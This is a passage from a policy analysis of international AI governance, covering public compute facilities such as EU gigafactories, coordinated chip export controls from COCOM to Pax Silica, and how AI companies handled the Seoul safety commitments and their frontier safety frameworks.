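The gap between public and private AI computing is very large. The research group Epoch AI tracks data centres through satellite images and permits. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the IT power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, at about 946 megawatts, compared with the average of about 800 used by the city of San Diego. By November, a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had overtaken it in power, at about 1,037 megawatts, but Colossus 2 still had the most computing capacity.

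Power is a rough measure of computing capacity because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI therefore also counts in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak performance of an Nvidia H100 chip. It estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity, which implies roughly 1.16 million for Colossus 2.

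McNeil reports that a gigafactory with 100,000 chips would be about four times as powerful as the data centres now running in the EU, which suggests that the largest public site has about 25,000 chips. If each of those chips is equivalent to one H100, Colossus 2 has about 46 times the capacity of that site.

| Facility | Approximate H100-equivalents | Share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest EuroHPC site today | 25,000 | 2% |
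| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 7% |
| One gigafactory, if each chip equals 2.5 H100s | 250,000 | 22% |
| Seven such gigafactories | 1,750,000 | 151% |
| Colossus 2 | 1,160,000 | 100% |

The gigafactory comparison favors Europe because it sets facilities planned for 2028 against one that already exists. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* earlier projected that the largest single training run could need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years. All seven gigafactories together would fall short of that, even if they were used only for that run.

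A gigafactory could still train a powerful model. If each of its 100,000 chips performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, roughly what an H100 achieves in training, a training run using all of them would pass the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about three days.

### Why CERN was easier to share

People who want governments to build advanced AI together often point to CERN. Twelve European states signed its founding convention in 1953. Members contribute according to their national income, and Germany, the largest contributor, pays roughly a fifth. Yet each member has one vote in the governing council, which decides most questions by simple majority.

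Suppose three members have national incomes of 100, 60 and 40. At CERN they would pay 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the budget and have one vote each, so the two smaller members could outvote the largest. Under EuroHPC's rules for decisions about a particular machine, three countries that paid in those proportions would hold 25, 15 and 10 per cent of the votes, and the European Commission would hold the other 50. The Commission and the largest payer could decide without the other two countries. Large countries accept equal votes more easily when they do not expect to lose anything vital by being outvoted.

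Sharing is fairly safe in particle physics. CERN's convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. A country that learns about a new particle from a paper gains almost as much as one that helped pay for the experiment, and neither gains a weapon or a product. Work at CERN did produce something of enormous commercial value, the World Wide Web, which the laboratory made free for anyone to use in 1993.

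The main product of an AI laboratory is a trained model, which its owner can sell, keep secret or use in war. The members would have to agree on who could use the model and for what, unless they published it, in which case criminals and rivals could use it too. EuroHPC has already moved away from CERN's approach to military work. Under the 2021 law, its supercomputers should focus on civilian uses, but the EU could claim time on them for security and defence. The wording in force since January 2026 omits the civilian focus.

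AI chips also fall behind within a few years, whereas CERN has used its Large Hadron Collider since 2008, long enough for members to take turns and for slow budget negotiations to do little harm. If governments have fixed the design in advance, a delay like the one over the gigafactories can use up much of the chips' useful life.

CERN is also weaker evidence that rival countries can share a facility than its admirers suggest. Its scientists worked with Soviet physicists during the Cold War, but neither the Soviet Union nor the United States was ever a member. CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine. Its record mainly shows that friendly countries can share an expensive machine for decades.

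### What middle powers agreed in 2026

Middle powers are countries with substantial wealth or expertise that are well behind the United States and China in AI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that none of them can match the two leaders alone, but together they can preserve some choice. Their actual agreements are less collective than that. *A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI*, an analysis from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington (AGSI), describes three of the arrangements below.

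| Arrangement | Stage reached in 2026 | Planned size |
|---|---|---|
| Oman and the UK: data centre in Salalah | Signed in October | Over $1.3 billion in the first phase |
| Abu Dhabi's MGX, France's Bpifrance and Mistral AI: data centres across France | Plans announced in June | Up to 3 gigawatts |
| UAE investment in Germany | Package announced in September | About 1 gigawatt, within a €40 billion package |
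| EU gigafactories | Law adopted in January, bidding open | Up to seven sites |
| Joint frontier model built by several middle powers | Proposal | None agreed |

The French plan alone would provide about three times the power of Colossus 2, if the partners build all of it. But the Gulf deals are investments rather than shared facilities. Mistral, a French developer, would get priority use of the French sites, and Yamna, a British-founded company, would develop the one in Oman. AGSI's account of the deals does not mention guaranteed computing time or votes for the governments, both of which EuroHPC's members have.

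European developers have practical reasons to deal with Gulf states because they need money and chips, and the Gulf states need customers for their data centres. The conditions attached to American chips limit whom the Gulf states can serve, but European companies raise fewer security concerns in Washington than Chinese ones. The war with Iran has given Gulf investors another reason to build abroad, since Iranian attacks have hit data centres in the region. In September the UAE was reportedly reconsidering the design of its main AI campus and might spread it over several sites, though the developer, G42, said construction was going as planned. Any group that puts most of its computing power in one place faces the same danger.

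Whether middle powers should pool compute depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy stresses uncertainty about how fast the best models improve and how far ahead they are of cheap or open alternatives. If the gap stays small, countries can get most of the benefit by adopting existing models, and an expensive shared data centre adds little. If the gap is large and growing, a project that takes years to open may never catch up. Pooling looks most useful between those extremes, where a moderately large computer can still train a competitive model and buying access from abroad is risky. Winter-Levy thinks that in almost every scenario countries gain from controlling something the leaders need, such as a step in making chips.

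### Does access depend on safety?

No shared computing facility appears to require its users to pass a safety test or report incidents before they can train a model. The 2026 regulation sets detailed conditions for gigafactories, but they concern money, ownership and European security. Governments that fund a site must approve any change of control, any significant change in the site's strategic purpose, and any access for foreign entities that might threaten the EU's interests. The criteria for choosing operators include "security and trustworthiness", but only as part of the quality of service.

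The AI factories are similar. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access* describes an entry-level scheme that admits users first come, first served within two working days, after checks of eligibility and technical fit. A larger scheme offers up to 50,000 chip-hours, with approval in four working days, according to LUMI's *Access calls for AI Factories*. Quick approval makes sense at this scale, because training a model with 10²⁵ operations would take about 7 million chip-hours on the assumption used above, or 140 of these larger allocations.

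The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, a Commission website, says that AI developed in the gigafactories will follow EU standards on safety, security and ethics. This may only refer to existing law. The AI Act already requires developers who offer models with systemic risk in the EU to evaluate them and report serious incidents, wherever the models were trained, so training in a gigafactory adds no further duties under the Act.

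### Using access as a lever

Governments that own computing time could attach conditions to its use. A developer that wanted more than, say, a million chip-hours would first have to agree to let an AI safety institute evaluate the model during training and before release, and to report serious incidents within a few days. The facility's operator already records who uses the machine and for how long, and could suspend a developer that broke the agreement.

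This would avoid several problems that make other AI agreements fragile. Members would inspect their own data centres, not a rival's. The penalty would be simple and quick. Courts could also enforce the conditions, since EuroHPC's contracts with gigafactory operators give jurisdiction to the EU's Court of Justice. The political commitments between the United States and China have no comparable means of enforcement.

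EuroHPC could require safety tests for large training runs on the EU's share of gigafactory time without a new law, because its governing board sets the conditions for that share. Host countries could do the same with theirs. Extending the rule to the companies' share would be harder, because bidders have prepared their offers based on published terms. Those terms also allow large foreign cloud companies to become major customers whose services may fall outside the rules on European sovereignty. These customers would probably resist safety conditions too.

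Developers will accept conditions on the use of public computing facilities only if access saves them more than the conditions cost. Suppose public computing time saves a developer €2 million compared with a commercial provider. It will accept tests and delays that cost it €700,000, but if they cost €3 million, it will rent chips elsewhere. The largest developers have their own data centres and would not need to apply.

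A shared facility could also help safety without refusing anyone access. Reserving one per cent of a 100,000-chip gigafactory for safety institutes would give them almost 9 million chip-hours a year. They could then test models with more computing power, and smaller members of the joint testing network could run models themselves.

### Another competitor in the race?

The main objection to shared public computers is that they make AI more powerful in more places. EuroHPC openly intends its gigafactories to strengthen European competitiveness and support frontier models. The regulation also allows free computing time for "open-frontier" models, which developers must make widely available to European public authorities, scientists and businesses. Testing before release matters most if developers do this by publishing the weights, but the regulation does not require such testing.

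Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument against racing would apply here. Another serious competitor gives the leaders more reason to hurry, and a developer trying to catch up may spend less time on safety. Supporters can reply that Europe will use advanced AI anyway, so the choice is between relying on foreign models and building some of its own. European governments with their own experts and computers might also have more influence over international rules.

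The objection is weaker at the planned size, because a gigafactory with about a fifth of Colossus 2's present capacity is unlikely to change how fast American or Chinese companies work. But its small size also limits its use for improving safety, since the developers of the most capable models can ignore European conditions. If governments later built a facility large enough to attract those developers, they would have more influence over safety, but the risk of speeding up development would also grow. Conditions would be harder to add once companies depended on having access without them.

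## Coordinated export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment

In January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding to keep advanced chipmaking machines out of China, and each government then wrote its own rules. China is not a party to the arrangement, so its consent is not needed, as it would be for an incident channel.

### Why three countries were enough

A factory builds a chip in layers. For each layer, machines deposit a thin film on a silicon wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it and etch away the marked parts. They repeat this dozens of times, with inspections in between. Finer patterns fit more switches on a chip.

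| Step | Leading suppliers | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence | US |
| Coating the wafer and developing the pattern | Tokyo Electron | Japan |
| Projecting the finest patterns | ASML | Netherlands |
| Projecting less fine patterns | ASML, Nikon | Netherlands, Japan |
| Depositing and etching films | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | US, Japan |
| Inspection | KLA | US |

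The supply chain is narrowest at lithography, the step that projects circuit patterns onto silicon. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, describes ASML as the bottleneck. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML sells machines that use it. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can make fairly advanced chips if the factory exposes the same layer several times, but this costs more and spoils more chips.

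Factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most advanced chips, but they use the same machines. The United States also claims authority over foreign products made with American technology, so it could stop Nvidia's Taiwanese-made chips from going to China without Taiwan's agreement. Three governments could therefore impose controls that would otherwise have required a much larger group.

The exporting countries still had a collective action problem. When two countries make similar chipmaking machines, either can take the sales the other gives up by restricting exports. EUV lithography machines are an exception because only the Netherlands sells them, so no other country can undercut a Dutch ban.

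### One understanding, three sets of rules

The United States was the first to impose export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, on 7 October 2022. American toolmakers then lost Chinese orders that Dutch and Japanese competitors could still fill, and the US government pressed the Netherlands and Japan to adopt controls too. The three governments reached an understanding in Washington on 27 January 2023 but have never published a text, probably in part to avoid provoking Beijing.

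| | United States | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rules in force | October 2022 | July 2023 | September 2023 |
| Main items | AI chips and chipmaking equipment | 23 types of chipmaking equipment | Advanced DUV lithography and some deposition equipment |
| Destinations | Names China | Names no country, but eases exports to 42 friendly destinations | Names no country; exports outside the EU need a licence |
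| Citizens' work | Americans need a licence to support advanced Chinese factories | No equivalent | No equivalent |

The Dutch government had already been withholding a licence for EUV sales to China since 2019. The last row of the table matters most for machines that Chinese factories already own. Dutch and Japanese engineers could often still service advanced production lines that American engineers no longer could.

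The United States has tried both pressure and accommodation to close such gaps. In October 2023 it extended its own controls to some older ASML machines, and the Dutch government took over the licensing of those machines a year later. In December 2024 the United States claimed control over more foreign-made equipment but exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan, leaving the two governments to regulate their own companies. Gaps remain, and in November 2026 ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) described a Senate proposal that would force both allies to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

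Secrecy made the understanding easier to reach but makes it harder to hold governments to their promises. Dutch members of parliament cannot check whether their government promised more than it enacted, and American senators cannot tell whether an ally is breaking its promise or made a narrower one than they assumed.

### COCOM and the Toshiba–Kongsberg case

Western governments ran a similar arrangement throughout the Cold War. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM, began work in Paris in 1950 and eventually had 17 members, including Japan and most of NATO. It had no treaty. Members agreed unanimously on lists of goods to withhold from communist countries, and each enforced them under its own laws. A member could ask the others to approve an exception for a particular sale. In the 1970s the United States, which usually wanted the strictest lists, asked for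 more exceptions than any other member.

The best-known breach began in 1981, when a Soviet trading agency ordered four large milling machines from Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company. The machines could cut metal along nine axes, which made them suitable for shaping quiet submarine propellers, and COCOM's rules barred their sale. Toshiba Machine told Japanese officials it was exporting a simpler model. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computer controls. The Soviet Union paid about $17 million.

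An employee of a Japanese trading firm involved in the deal reported it to COCOM in December 1985, after the machines had been installed in Leningrad. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine, accepted its denial and reopened the case only after the Americans produced evidence. In 1988 a Tokyo court fined the company two million yen and gave two executives suspended sentences. The US Congress was much harsher, barring imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years.

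How much the sale helped the Soviet navy is uncertain, since its submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived. But the seller had a clear incentive to sell, because it kept the whole profit while the cost of tracking quieter submarines fell mainly on the American navy. Detecting the sale took about three years and depended on an informer.

A larger dispute, this time between governments, began in 1982 when President Reagan tried to stop European companies from using American technology in a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France and others told their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan gave way within months. COCOM survived both disputes because its members agreed that the Soviet Union was a military threat, and it closed in 1994, soon after that threat disappeared. The Netherlands and Japan have no settled view that China is such a threat, and China is one of their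 toolmakers' largest customers.

### What the controls have achieved

The ban on EUV machines has held best, and ASML has not shipped one to China. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The Chinese government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

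Sales of other machines to China rose. China's share of ASML's machine sales grew from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third, when the Dutch rules were about to take full effect. ASML said many of these were old orders for less advanced factories, but the months between the understanding and the rules also gave buyers time to stock up. In October 2025 the House of Representatives' China committee reported that the five largest toolmakers had sold China $38 billion of equipment in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022. It found that mismatched rules had let foreign companies sell to Chinese firms that American companies could not supply.

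Chinese factories have used this equipment to make AI chips, though in modest numbers. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year. Bloomberg later reported that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its main model in 2026. Some of the parts in Huawei's chips came from abroad. CSIS estimated that Taiwan's TSMC had made more than two million chip dies that reached Huawei through an intermediary, which added more to Huawei's supply than several years of small-scale smuggling could have.

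Smuggled chips are harder to count. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number entering China in 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a central estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to show whether enforcement is improving.

The United States has also loosened its own rules. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, which replaced the presumption that it would refuse licences for certain chips with case-by-case review. The rule limited sales of each product to China to half the volume sold in the United States. If American customers bought a million of Nvidia's H200 chips, China could buy 500,000, about six times the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Horinger.

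China has not bought many H200s, still the best chip it is allowed to buy. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said in November that there had been a "paucity of orders" because the Chinese were building their own chips. He thought they were "probably many years behind". Bessent has an interest in saying that American policy is working, but weak demand for a better foreign chip suggests that Beijing now values independence above short-term performance.

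The controls have probably limited Chinese developers' computing power more than the quality of their models. In the British institute's hacking tests, two Chinese models were only months behind. Part of the computing gap would exist even without the controls, because American companies spend far more on data centres. Chinese developers have also been able to use American chips by renting them abroad.

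### Renting chips in other countries

A chip in Malaysia can train a model for a customer in Beijing over the internet. American rules already required a licence to export advanced chips to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed this in May 2026 guidance, described in Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But a non-Chinese company could buy the chips and rent them to Chinese companies. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, says this was not illegal until November, and that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent were among the customers.

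Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres across Southeast Asia. American investigators suspect it of diverting some of them to China, which Megaspeed denies. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, but the department did not restrict such sales until late 2026. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News. If so, the United States enforced its own export controls loosely to protect a trade truce, much as COCOM's members sometimes did.

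### The rules of 16 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the new restrictions in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Unusually, the announcement says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, although the Commerce Department issued it.

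The first part, on remote access, requires a licence from anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. At the training speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, 760 chips would need more than a year to reach 10²⁵ operations.

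Connected data centres count as one, so an operator cannot present a large cluster as several small ones. But ten unconnected operators could each rent 700 chips to the same Chinese customer. The customer could more easily use those chips to run finished models than to train a large new one, because training requires chips to exchange data constantly.

The second part requires licences to ship the most advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the United States thinks chips are likely to be diverted. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Garekar notes that the exemption favours Amazon, Microsoft and Google over local competitors in Singapore.

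The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The public can comment until 19 January.

Partners seem to have had little influence on the new US rules on AI chip exports. Singapore's ministries said within hours that they were studying the details and had "been engaging" American officials on scope and implementation, wording that does not show when those talks began. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, was still seeking clarity when *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* (Stan, 2026) reported her remarks. Singapore also complains that American investigators did little to help its inquiry into suspected false declarations about servers.

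Malaysia has more to lose. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that American companies could be made to export the chips they produce in Malaysia only to the United States, but he would not stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own market (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). Days later he sent two ministers to ask chipmakers about the effect on jobs, and tens of thousands of jobs could be affected, according to the same newspaper's *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026).

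American officials have had to back down on chip controls before. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted every country into tiers for chip licences. In May, amid protests from companies and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and the November rule formally removed most of it.

### Pax Silica

The United States has also built a larger and looser group around the supply chain. The United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. The Netherlands did not sign. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) gives the full text, which covers minerals, energy, chips, data centres and AI models.

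The declaration's signatories promise to reduce "excessive dependencies", cooperate on screening investments and "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to AI technology. They also say cooperation is important for enforcing each country's own policies on sensitive technology, which is the closest the declaration comes to export controls. It sets no common list of restricted goods, and Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), calls it non-binding.

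It contains no AI safety obligation. The text says that "trustworthy systems are essential" to security and prosperity, but it has no provisions for testing models, reporting incidents or limiting what developers may build.

Ten more signatories joined Pax Silica at a summit in June 2026, including the Netherlands, Germany and the EU, and ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counted 25 by August. At the summit, 35 countries also signed a separate statement on AI opportunity, which MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. The group is therefore inclined to oppose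 the kind of safety rules that a comprehensive treaty would contain.

Pax Silica has also produced little so far. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* supports the initiative but found "few tangible outcomes" after the summit. The paper lists a training scheme with Stanford University and a pilot project to speed trusted cargo through Panama. The pilot could eventually help customs officers trace chips.

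In November ten Pax Silica members, again without the Netherlands, signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology from unauthorised transfer or misuse (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). The declaration creates five working groups but no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had observed in March that Pax Silica's offer of access came with no licensing requirements "yet". Although Singapore is a founding member of Pax Silica and signed the declaration, Washington announced on 16 November, the day news of the signing appeared, that chip exports to Singapore would need a licence.

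### Time for safety, or a reason to race

Supporters argue that a lead in computing power lets developers slow down when they need to. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that if the United States did not sell chips to China, the race would be between him and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and the two of them could work something out. In prisoner's dilemma terms, controls would remove the player least likely to trust the others.

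This works only if the leaders spend the extra time on safety, and the controls do not require them to. Bessent instead called keeping the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and a government that thinks this way will want its companies to hurry.

The United States could also use export controls as leverage in negotiations, since China wants relief from them and Washington could later withdraw that relief. But Washington has kept export controls out of its AI talks with Beijing. When Trump approved H200 sales to China in December 2025, he asked for 25 per cent of the revenue but not for any promise about safety.

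Critics say the controls convince China that cooperation is a trap. Three days after the Dutch published their rules in June 2023, China announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle" that is blockading the supply chain. China still agreed to an incident channel despite the controls.

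The claim that export controls push China towards self-reliance is partly right. China was subsidising its chip industry years before 2022, but its companies could still buy better machines and chips abroad. Controls gave domestic suppliers guaranteed customers. Suppose China would match foreign AI chips in 2035 without controls and in 2032 with them, but controls would leave it with far less computing power until 2032. Controls would then help if the most dangerous systems arrived before 2032. They would do harm if those systems arrived between 2032 and 2035, when China would have as much computing power as it could build and no supplier could cut it off. Nobody knows when China will catch up or when such systems will arrive, and much of the disagreement about controls comes from different guesses about those dates.

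The controls may also matter for safety because the November rule requires data centres to find out who their customers are and who owns those customers, which inspectors of a treaty on large training runs would also need to know. But China has reason to see such checks as tools for containing it. In July 2025, as American lawmakers proposed building location tracking into exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its chips contained backdoors. China would be more likely to accept tracking technology that it helped to design and that applied equally to American data centres.

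## The Seoul safety commitments and what companies did with them

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks, and not to build or release a model whose risks they could not keep within limits. Most leading developers have published such plans. But since early 2025, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have each made the strictest parts of their plans depend on what competitors do.

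### What the companies promised

The British and South Korean governments hosted the summit and announced the promises, known as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of the original signatories are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu.ai (China). Nvidia, Magic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined in February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported.

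The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced it. The company had to assess each frontier model against those thresholds before release and explain what it would do if a model crossed one. If no safeguard could bring the risk back below the threshold, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

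That last promise is stricter than anything the United States and China have agreed on AI, but the commitments leave companies a lot of discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds, judges whether a model has crossed them, and may withhold commercially sensitive information. It may also change its "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" as long as it explains the change publicly. Because the promise not to deploy is in paragraph IV, a company can argue that it may revise that promise too.

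Governments were supposed to limit companies' freedom to set their own risk thresholds. At the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the EU set out to develop shared thresholds in time for the Paris summit, according to the law firm Freshfields. They did not produce any, so each company was left to set its own. The Paris summit ended with a general declaration that the United States and Britain declined to sign.

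There was already some reason to doubt voluntary promises. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, the first in this series, four developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

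### Twelve frameworks from twenty companies

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, first proposed such frameworks in 2023 and keeps a list of them, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, the list had twelve frameworks, including a draft from xAI, so at most 60 per cent of the twenty signatories had published on time. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted the same twelve companies that December.

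The deadline probably made some difference. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit and might have kept them without it. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, which suggests that the Paris summit was part of the reason.

The eight companies without a framework were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai. Some had an excuse, because the commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft before it signed. Zhipu's case is more serious because it makes GLM-5.2, one of the Chinese models that the British institute later found to be only months behind the best at hacking. The Seoul commitments are one of the few arrangements in which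 Chinese and American developers have made the same promise, but so far none of the three Chinese signatories has published a framework, while some American ones have.

METR also recorded which frameworks contain the three elements at the centre of the Seoul promise.

| Company | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
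| Amazon, xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | No |
| Eight other signatories | No framework | No framework | No framework |

Only six of the twenty companies had all three in December 2025. The table records what companies wrote, not whether they followed it, and a "yes" can cover very different levels of commitment. xAI's framework lists thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". Magic promised to develop detailed tests for dangerous abilities before releasing its most advanced coding models.

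### What counts as a threshold

The thresholds are mostly qualitative, and they differ between companies. For biological weapons, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. A model reached Anthropic's equivalent threshold in 2025 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such weapons. G42 describes a person with only introductory biology experience. Microsoft has four levels, and a model that helps someone with a doctorate to develop a known threat reaches only the second, "Medium".

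The fixed date in OpenAI's definition is useful. Suppose each new model raises a novice's chance of success by one percentage point. No model looks dangerous compared with its predecessor, but after ten models the chance has risen by ten points. A company that compares its model with whatever is already on the market would miss the cumulative increase.

Even a precise threshold depends on the company's judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not yet reached one of its thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. No outsider had the authority to overrule it. Shared thresholds would at least have let people compare such decisions across companies, so the governments' failure to agree on any in 2025 also weakened the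 companies' promises.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card, a document describing a model's abilities and safety tests, until 16 April. Critics said the card lacked detail. In August, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. The company told TIME that it had given the model to Britain's AI Security Institute only after release. It also said it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers had examined the model.

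Both sides can find support in the commitments. The companies promised to assess risks before deployment, report publicly on each model's capabilities and limitations, and explain how outsiders are involved. But the commitments set no date for publishing the report. They call for testing by outsiders but do not require a company to give a government institute access before release. Google also called the March release experimental and published a longer report when it released the final version in June.

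Google probably did not break the wording of its promise, but it defeated much of the purpose, since a report published three weeks late cannot help anyone decide whether to use the model in the meantime. OpenAI used a different gap that April when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model was not a frontier model and so fell outside the commitments.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind rewrite their frameworks

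OpenAI's second framework, from April 2025, keeps the central promise not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. The framework also adds a category for AI that improves itself and a requirement to report on how well safeguards work.

However, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, one of the four categories in its 2023 framework, and said it would handle that risk through its rules for users. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the decision, and it would have to remain more cautious than the competitor. Those conditions would make it difficult to relax the requirements quietly, but a developer only slightly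 more cautious than a reckless competitor could still release something dangerous.

Google DeepMind went in the opposite direction on persuasion. Its third framework, from September 2025, added harmful manipulation to the dangers it tracks. The framework also covers misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The Seoul commitments do not make a company's promises depend on what other companies do, but in February 2025, the month they fell due, Google DeepMind added a warning that its use of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

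### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic, the company with the oldest framework, made the clearest reversal. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would need. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 and no longer contains that general promise.

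The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The two differ most on AI that could dramatically speed up research. The industry recommendations call for a strong argument that even attackers backed by the most capable states could not steal or misuse the model. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research projects, close monitoring of its internal work and regular reports, and says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

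Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem. It argues that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. States face the same prisoner's dilemma over limits on AI. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation "has not yet arisen", but gave up the promise because it expected to face that choice. Two weeks earlier, it had reported that it was getting hard to rule out that a model had reached one of its thresholds. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

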